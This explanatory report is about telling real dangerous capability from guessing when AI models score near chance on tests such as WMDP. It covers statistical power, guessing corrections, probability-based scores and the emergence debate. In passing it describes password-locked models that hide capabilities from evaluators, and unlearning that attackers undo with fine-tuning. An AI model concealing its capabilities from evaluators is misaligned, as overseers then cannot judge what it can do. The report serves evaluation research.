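# Detecting Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Test Scores Rise Above Chance

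## What does a chance-level score mean, and why does it matter for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as attacking a power grid's computers or troubleshooting work on a biological weapon. Developers of large language models rely on these tests to decide how to train a model, whether to release it and what safeguards to add. Many of the tests are multiple-choice exams. With four options per question, a model that guesses gets about 25% right. A model that has begun to learn the subject may score the same, so a developer cannot tell the two apart from the score alone.

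Researchers have tried to separate them by scoring answer probabilities, changing the prompt, sampling many answers, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks, and briefly training the model on the task. Why these methods could work depends on how a language model produces an answer.

### How probabilities become a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. A token with logit *z* gets the probability e^*z* divided by the sum of e^*z* over the vocabulary. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities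 instead.

Take a harmless question: which planet is closest to the Sun? The options are (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. A common way to grade a model is to put the question and the options in the prompt, end with the cue "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the rule as

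*ŷ* = argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of log *p*(ℓ | *x*),

where *x* is the formatted question and *ŷ* is the letter that counts as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which *ŷ* is correct. A model that gives B a probability of 0.40 and A a probability of 0.38 earns the full point. Swap the two numbers and it earns nothing.

### The floor

The chance level, or floor, is the score expected from random guessing. On a question with *k* options it is 1/*k*, so 25% with four options and 50% with two. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) corrects for the floor *c* on each item by subtracting *c* from the accuracy and dividing by 1 − *c*. This puts guessing at zero and perfect accuracy at one, which makes tests with different floors easier to compare.

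A test's format can make the chance-level score much lower than the 25% expected on a four-option exam. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, each item lists four to ten statements, and a model must select every true statement and no false ones. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement item right and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten statements. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to Reflection AI. That is well above chance on this test, though it would look like guessing on a four-option exam.

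On open-ended tasks, the chance-level score is close to zero. The sum of two three-digit numbers lies between 200 and 1,998, so a random guess in that range is right about once in 1,800 tries. The chance of producing a working computer program or a complete laboratory plan by luck is even smaller.

### WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge

The best-known multiple-choice test in this area is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous material or leads up to it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive items, including 122 in biosecurity. The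 published test has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Leading models score far above chance. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0% on the biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports about 82% on biology and 71% on chemistry. The open-weight models that Reflection AI compared on chemistry scored from 58.6% to 78.2%.

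The nominal floor of 25% is too low for part of this test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. The baseline model they trained, with 6.9 billion parameters, reached 50%, only four points higher. To get around such shortcuts, they built two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other, a cloze test, leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer, corrected for length.

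Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. They do not claim that a model with a high score can help, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of an attack. The inference from a low score to missing knowledge is the weak part of the argument, because a model can also score at chance for other reasons.

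### Four states behind one score

A model may score at chance because it has no relevant ability, so its ranking of the answer letters is unrelated to the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models that come close to this state by removing text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data. These models scored at chance on the cloze version of WMDP.

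The ability may also exist but be too weak to change the top-ranked answer. The rows below give invented numbers for the planet question at three checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In each row, the four answer letters have a total probability of 0.80, and other tokens have the remaining 0.20. The choice share is the correct option's probability divided by the total for all four options.

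| Checkpoint | A (Venus) | B (Mercury) | C (Mars) | D (Earth) | Choice share of B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Late | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1 |

By the middle checkpoint, the model has largely ruled out Mars and Earth, but it still earns no points. The same thing can happen across a whole test. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus *b* to the logit of the letter A on every question, and its knowledge adds *d* to the logit of the correct letter. As long as *d* is smaller than *b*, the model picks A every time, and its score equals the share of questions whose answer is A, about a quarter. As the model learns, *d* could grow from zero to just under *b* without changing the score.

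The prompt or answer format can also hide a strong ability. Reflection AI ran into a small case of this when it instructed models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where the last word stood for the chosen options. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the testing software treated their clear answers as missing. The company removed the sign before grading so that these models would not lose points for it.

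Finally, training may have removed the ability or suppressed it. Li and colleagues developed an "unlearning" method that alters a model's internal activations on hazardous text while trying to leave everything else unchanged. It lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the WMDP biology questions, and by only 1.5 points on a broad academic exam. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the ability was removed. However, O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing unlearning methods with at most several hundred steps of further training. If so, a score near 29% may reflect a hidden ability that a little more training would restore.

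Refusal is another form of suppression, and it affects some question formats much more than others. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that leading models of the time almost never refused WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. They then had a model rewrite the questions in open-ended form and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. Three of the four models tested complied with only 10–15% of these. A grader who counted refusals as wrong answers would give those three models scores of 15% or lower, however much chemistry they knew.

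### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines three terms for these cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French to English, the prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. If a reasonable prompt would elicit the capability but the developer or auditor does not know of one, the capability is *hidden* from them.

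Bad results on any number of prompts cannot show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist. This matters more in practice when results depend heavily on the method of testing, as they sometimes do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps). Changing the method of testing affected results on those tasks much more than changing the model version did.

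The definition of possessing deliberately covers only what a user could get from a model through prompts. It excludes what could be added by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it as well as prompt it. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their own experiments use fine-tuning to try to recover abilities they had hidden behind a password. The broader term *elicitation* covers any change of prompt, sampling or training meant to make a model show the ability it has. A *latent capability* is an ability that the model has but does not show under the test's ordinary prompt and scoring. This is slightly wider than possession without exhibition because it includes the middle checkpoint above, where a finer score reveals partial knowledge that perhaps no prompt can yet turn into good answers.

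### Where the floor still matters in 2026

Leading models score near 90% on WMDP, so chance-level scores are mostly no longer a problem for those models on that test. Smaller models still score closer to chance. Misjudging their capabilities can be a permanent mistake if their weights are public, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people hold.

Some models score near chance by design, because their developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that filtering has become the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.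 Evaluators hope such a model will score at chance, but if it does, they still have to decide whether to trust the result.

New tests can be hard enough that even the strongest systems score near the bottom again. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests a harmless skill, models carry out long pieces of legal work and get credit for a task only if the result meets every criterion an expert has set. The five leading models that xAI lists score between 2.5% and 15.8%.

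Tests of whole dangerous tasks can also produce mostly zero scores. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Half had help from Beam and half from another open model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56 points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The median score of zero supports that conclusion, but ten people per group is too few to tell whether the 56 was a fluke or an early sign that the model can help novices.

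Chance-level scores matter most when a developer is forecasting what the next, larger model will do. Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such scores can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at a larger scale, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

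### Emergence, lead, false alarms and misses

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues measure scale mainly in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did clearly better. On three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3's performance jumped from near zero at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and that of another model, LaMDA, at 10²³. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower it.

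Their definition of emergence treats a chance-level score as meaning that the model lacks the ability. In Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, such a score shows only that the smaller models did not exhibit the ability. It is safer to use "emergence" to describe scores, meaning a rise from chance to clearly better performance as models grow or train for longer. Researchers separately dispute whether the ability itself arrives suddenly or the metric only makes it look that way. The examples above are also all harmless, so using them to predict how dangerous abilities arrive is an extrapolation.

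An early warning is an alarm that is raised while the ordinary score is still at chance and is followed by the capability. Its *lead* is the gap between the alarm and the capability's appearance, measured in training steps, compute or time. PaLM beat chance on Word in Context at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so a measurement that flagged the task at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about GPT-3's scale, would have given a roughly eightfold lead in compute. A *miss* is a capability that appears without an earlier alarm.

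A *false alarm* is an alarm for a capability that does not arrive by some cut-off, such as a given amount of training compute. Suppose someone had raised the alarm for Word in Context at GPT-3's scale and set the cut-off at 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. The alarm would have counted as false, because DeepMind's Chinchilla was still at chance at that scale. It would have counted as correct with a cut-off high enough to include PaLM, which scored above chance.

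Researchers can also count false alarms with a *negative control*, a model or task where they know the ability is absent. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are close to a negative control for hazardous biology. The team searched for a change to the models' internal activations that would make them answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version. The team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice exams. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice questions could have mistaken those tricks for hidden knowledge of biology.

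## How much ability can a chance-level score hide?

A model that guesses will rarely score exactly 25%, because a test has a limited number of questions and luck does not even out completely. On 200 four-option questions, a guesser gets 50 right on average. The standard error measures how far a typical result strays from the average. For a guesser with success probability *p* on each of *n* questions, it is

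√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. Before an evaluator can call a model better than chance, its score has to pass a threshold that guessers seldom reach. A one-sided test at the 5% level puts this threshold 1.645 standard errors above the floor, so that about one guesser in twenty passes by luck. On this test the threshold is about 30%, or 61 correct answers.

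### Knowing a few of the answers

Suppose a model knows a fraction *q* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

*a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/4.

A model that knows 5% of the answers therefore scores 28.75% on average. On the 200-question test, it would pass the 30% threshold only about a third of the time. The probability that a test detects an effect of a given size is its power, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. The number of questions this takes is

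*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the guesser's accuracy and *p*₁ the model's. With 0.25 and 0.2875, it comes to about 850 questions. The table applies the same formula to tests of other sizes, including the three parts of WMDP.

| Number of questions | Score needed to rule out guessing | Smallest share of known answers detected 80% of the time |
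|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.1% | 21% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 10% |
| 408 (WMDP chemistry) | 28.5% | 7% |
| 1,273 (WMDP biology) | 27.0% | 4% |
| 1,987 (WMDP cybersecurity) | 26.6% | 3% |

Halving the detectable share takes roughly four times as many questions. The WMDP rows are best cases because they use the nominal floor of 25%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, arrives at a similar number of questions for the different problem of telling whether one model beats another. In his example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. He also recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which removes the noise from questions that are easy or hard for both. A developer could compare successive checkpoints this way to see whether the newer one had improved, which can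 happen while both still score near chance.

### Correcting for guessing

Solving the formula for expected accuracy for *q*, with *k* options instead of four, gives

*q* = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

This rescaling sets the expected score from guessing to zero, and here it estimates the share of known answers. Examiners call it the correction for guessing and often write it with counts. If every wrong answer comes from a guess among *k* options, there are on average *k* − 1 wrong guesses for each lucky one. A test-taker with *R* right and *W* wrong answers therefore got about *W*/(*k* − 1) right by luck and knew about *R* − *W*/(*k* − 1). For 61 right and 139 wrong on a four-option test, the estimate is 14.7 known answers, or 7.3%.

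The correction makes the score easier to interpret but no more precise, because dividing by 0.75 also increases the standard error, from 3.1 to 4.1 points on 200 questions. On a longer test, the estimate can be informative even near chance. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions, which corrects to knowing 5.7% of the answers. With 1,273 questions, that score is 3.5 standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. Luck alone would rarely produce it, though test-taking tricks could.

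The correction also assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three scores 33%. The formula converts that score to 11% known answers, although the model knows no answer outright.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, drops the assumption that knowledge is all or nothing. Its three-parameter version gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly as

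*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* (no longer the accuracy) sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. The guessing parameter *c* is that probability when ability is very low. Analysts can estimate *c* from data instead of assuming 1/*k*. A clue in the wording raises it, and a tempting wrong option lowers it.

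This model also explains why scores near chance measure ability poorly. When ability is far below a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer barely changes with ability, but guessing still adds noise. With *a* = 1 and ability three units below the difficulty, a question with *c* = 0.25 carries only about an eighth as much information about ability as one with *c* = 0. Easier questions on the same skill, or open-ended ones, would reveal weak ability with fewer items.

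### When the floor is zero

On an open-ended task, a guesser almost never succeeds, so even one genuine success is evidence of ability. A result of no successes is harder to interpret. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing *n* independent tries in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a model that fails all of 300 tries could still have a true success rate of about 1%.

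For small *n*, the exact bound is a little lower than 3/*n*, but still high. In Reflection AI's trial of virus planning, nine of the ten novices who used Beam scored zero. If all ten had scored zero, the upper bound on the share of novices who score above zero would still have been 26%. Repeated attempts at one task bound the success rate only on that task, not on related tasks.

The textbook error bar fails when a model has zero successes. Its standard-error formula uses the observed success rate, so the error bar has zero width, as if the evaluator were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that textbook intervals were too narrow even when the success rate was not near zero. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval,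 an alternative formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For 0 successes in 20 tries, both extend from zero to about 16%.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas treat questions as independent, but many tests contain several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. When a problem has ten versions, a model without the relevant ability may choose the same option in all ten and score ten points if that option happens to be correct.

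The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. If the 200 questions come from 20 laboratory protocols, with ten questions on each, and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The test is then as precise as one with 71 independent questions, and the threshold for beating chance rises from 30% to about 33.4%.

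Real tests can be worse than this. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times larger once he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from templates, where problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about the same width in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only about half the time.

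Resampling whole templates from the test set raised coverage to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped designs by estimating the correlation from separate pilot questions. Developers who run the same test on many checkpoints could estimate this correlation from earlier models' results.

Official guidance has begun to cover these problems. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models of test results. Such models can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

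### Looking many times

A correctly computed 95% interval still misses the true value one time in twenty, and evaluators usually compute many intervals. *WordPolo* (2026) reports the scores of four language models on 50 word puzzles and again on 1,500. For three of the models, the score on the larger set fell inside the interval from the smaller set. Qwen 3, run without its reasoning mode, dropped from 36% to 18%, below the interval's lower end of 24%. At least one of four such intervals will miss about 19% of the time, so this miss may be just bad luck.

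Monitoring a model during training creates more chances for false alarms. A developer who runs 20 tests on each of 10 checkpoints makes 200 comparisons. If the model has none of the abilities being tested, a 5% significance level will still produce about 10 false alarms. These tend to occur at consecutive checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of what they have learned and answer the same questions. Three alarms in a row on one test may therefore all reflect the same chance result.

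Choosing the best of several prompts has the same effect. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *x* answers right, the probability that the best of *t* gets at least *x* right is 1 − *F*(*x* − 1)^*t*. On 200 four-option questions, the best of ten guessers scores about 29.7% on average, just below the threshold for a single try.

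Yauney and Mimno tested six language models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 16 harmless tasks, trying up to 200 prompts with different worked examples for each task. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were prompts.

An evaluator can also go wrong by checking results as they arrive and stopping once they look convincing. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

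An evaluator can measure evidence of above-chance ability on a four-option test by tracking the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit, which grows by 15% after each correct answer and shrinks by 5% after each wrong one. If the model is only guessing, these bets are fair, because 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. With a model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest, the gambler would reach 20 units after a little over 800 questions on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to auditors who choose what to test next based on earlier results.

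For a fixed set of tests, the simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But on an 850-question test, this stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting a model that knows 5% of the answers from 80% to 18%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 2,500 questions.

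The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false alarms and limits their expected share among all alarms, the false discovery rate. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that a guesser would score at least as high. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and raises an alarm for every test up to that rank. If about a third of the 200 tests contained a signal like the one above, the cut-off would settle near 0.01, and the procedure would catch about 58% of the signals. With only one or two real signals, the cut-off stays close to Bonferroni's. That case is more likely early in training, when a developer most wants a warning, so the procedure helps least then.

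*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared these corrections on data with planted effects. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Bonferroni, but a much smaller share of the results it flagged were real. A less demanding safeguard is to retest every alarm on fresh questions. On average, only one in twenty false alarms would pass a second test at the 5% level. A real signal with an 80% chance of detection in each test would pass both 64% of the time.

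### Scores below chance

A guesser can also score below chance through bad luck, but rarely far below it. On 200 four-option questions, fewer than one guesser in twenty gets 39 or fewer right. A model that reliably scores below chance systematically favors wrong answers, so its choices must contain some information about the right ones. With two options, reversing every answer would turn a score of 20% into 80%. In *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations* (2025), human participants also scored below chance on 36 of 230 chart-reading questions.

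Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, showed how growing knowledge can lower a score. They built NeQA, a set of two-option questions made by adding negations to ordinary ones, such as asking what a child does *not* want. Models that overlooked the negation gave the answer to the original question, which was always wrong. As models grew, their accuracy on the original questions rose steadily, while their ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones stayed low and then rose sharply. With plain prompts, three of the four model families got worse on NeQA as they grew, but all four improved with size when the prompts included worked examples that spelled out the reasoning.

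A simple formula reproduces the pattern. Suppose a model answers the original questions correctly with probability *r* and takes account of the negation with probability *s*, independently. Its accuracy on the negated questions is

*sr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.8, the score is 20% when *s* = 0, 50% when *s* = 0.5 and 80% when *s* = 1. When *s* = 0.5, the model scores exactly at chance, although it can answer four-fifths of the original questions. Adding more test questions would not reveal this ability, because the expected score is 50%.

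The resulting curve, a fall followed by a rise, is known as U-shaped scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes some of these falls to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but has different answers. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Larger models do the distractor task and are confidently wrong, and still larger ones may do the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) retested eleven tasks on which performance had fallen with model size, using versions of PaLM trained with up to five times more compute than the earlier models. Six became U-shaped, one improved throughout, and four kept falling. Adding one worked example to the prompt made those four U-shaped or flat. A below-chance score can therefore precede an ability, but it does not show whether or when performance will recover. Even on the U-shaped tasks,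 the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in performance hidden by flat overall scores. They ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. To detect small changes, they scored each question as −(choice share of the correct answer − 1)². On the hardest questions, performance fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled until about 3 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute, when the overall score began to rise sharply. Five other tasks with sudden rises showed similar patterns to varying degrees, while three tasks with steady improvement did not.

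Sorting questions by the results of the same models used to trace the curves can create part of this pattern. If 30 models guessed independently on four-option questions, they would average about 39% accuracy on the highest-scoring tenth of questions and about 11% on the lowest-scoring tenth. Luck cannot explain the near-zero accuracy that Wu and Lo found in the hardest groups, which implies that the models preferred the same wrong answers. They may have found the same distractor tempting or favored the same answer letter. Sorting the questions with one set of models and tracing the curves with another would remove the effect of luck, and shuffling the options would test the letter explanation.

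A similar problem affects claims that models agree on particular wrong answers. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, reports that over half of the wrong answers to a typical Amharic question fell on the same option, even though accuracy was near chance. It compares this with the 33% that each of three wrong options would get if the answers were spread evenly. But if ten models pick among three wrong options at random, the most popular one gets 49% of the picks on average, so the evidence for a shared error is much weaker than the comparison with 33% suggests.

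Wu and Lo also used their curves to forecast accuracy. They fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the take-off point, then averaged the two and converted the result to accuracy. This predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped fit missed. But they had identified the take-off point by hand from the full results, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this reliance on hindsight may limit predictions for new tasks. The MMLU forecast also failed when they lowered the compute cutoff for the data by a factor of about 1.6 and kept the same polynomials, though it still worked with a simpler curve for the easy questions.

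Average scores can also dip without any distractor. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned to count, and average accuracy on longer sequences fell and then rose as the models got wider. Among the training runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, wider models did steadily better. The dip came from a change in how often runs succeeded. A developer who trains only one large model of each size could mistake an unlucky run for evidence that models of that size lack the ability.

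## Do answer probabilities improve before accuracy does?

The software that grades a multiple-choice question computes a probability for every option, then keeps only the top-ranked option. On a test such as WMDP, scores that use the discarded probabilities can be calculated without running the model again. These scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so an evaluator needs to know what affects each one.

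### Five scores for one question

Take the question about the planet closest to the Sun again, this time with the planets' names as answers instead of letters. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the text of option *i* after the cue "Answer:", and let *p*₁ belong to the correct option. Five common scores follow from these numbers:

- The *answer log-probability* is log *p*₁. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.
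- The *choice share*, in this notation, is *s*₁ = *p*₁/Σ*p*ᵢ.
- The *margin* is *p*₁ minus the largest probability among the wrong options.
- The *Brier score* is Σ(*y*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)², where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and equal shares on four options give 0.75.
- *Accuracy* is 1 if *p*₁ is the largest of the probabilities and 0 otherwise.

The table follows invented probabilities through four stages of training.

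| Mercury (correct) | Venus | Mars | Earth | Log-probability | Choice share | Margin | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.009 | −4.61 | 25% | −0.002 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −2.30 | 25% | −0.02 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −2.30 | 33% | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −2.12 | 40% | +0.03 | 0.50 | 1 |

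Every probability grows tenfold between the first two rows, so the log-probability of the correct answer rises by 2.3 nats while the choice share stays at 25%. The model has learned that a planet's name belongs after "Answer:", but not which planet is right. In the third row, the probabilities of Mars and Earth fall, which raises the choice share to 33%. The log-probability of the correct answer does not change, and accuracy is still zero. An evaluator who tracked only the log-probability would have raised an alarm when the model learned the format and missed the point at which it learned something about planets.

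The margin has a related flaw, because it falls from −0.002 to −0.02 in the second row even though the model prefers Venus to Mercury by the same ratio as before. Subtracting log-probabilities instead of probabilities removes this effect. Mercury's log-probability minus that of the best wrong option is −0.18 in the first two rows, −0.10 in the third and +0.29 in the fourth.

Dividing by the total for all the options makes the choice share insensitive to format, but also makes it depend on the wrong options. A model can raise its share by ruling out obviously implausible answers, or by using clues such as answer length in WMDP's biology questions.

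If the wrong options are plausible, the choice share can be much less noisy than accuracy. A guesser's score on a single four-option question has a standard deviation of 0.43. Suppose the choice shares of a model near chance have a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. Detecting a two-point rise in their average with 80% power then takes about 150 questions, compared with about 2,900 for the same rise in accuracy. The advantage disappears if the model puts nearly all its probability on one option in each question, because its choice shares are then close to zero or one, like the scores used to calculate accuracy.

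Answers of different lengths need a further correction, since every extra token lowers the probability of a text. If a model gives a ten-token option a probability of 0.5 per token and a two-token option 0.1 per token, their total probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.01. The short option therefore ranks higher on total probability, but the long one ranks higher when the scores are averaged over tokens. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the loss on the correct answer by the answer's length in bytes, and ranks the options after normalising by their length in characters. The same model may score above chance under one convention and at chance under another, so a developer who compares checkpoints should choose a convention beforehand.

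Scoring only an answer's first token, such as its letter, avoids the problem of length, but *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) warns that first-token probabilities often don't match what a model writes when it generates freely. The paper therefore sums log-probabilities over whole answers, after giving all the candidates the same format and number of tokens.

### Is the sudden jump an effect of the metric?

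Researchers began to study these scores closely because of a dispute about emergence. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps come from the metric and that the models themselves improve gradually. The argument starts from the loss per token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, the probability of getting one token right is

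*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), with *c* > 0 and α < 0,

which rises smoothly towards one. Now suppose the task demands an answer of *L* tokens and gives credit only if all of them are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. For a five-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

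| Probability per token | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each 0.2 increase in *p* removes one wrong token, but accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At *p* = 0.3, a model has a 78% chance of getting none of 100 problems right.

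Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at the largest size. On the same outputs, token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a model's answer into the correct one, improved steadily. With more test problems, the team found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies. However, the team tested only four model sizes, so it is unclear whether progress between them was smooth.

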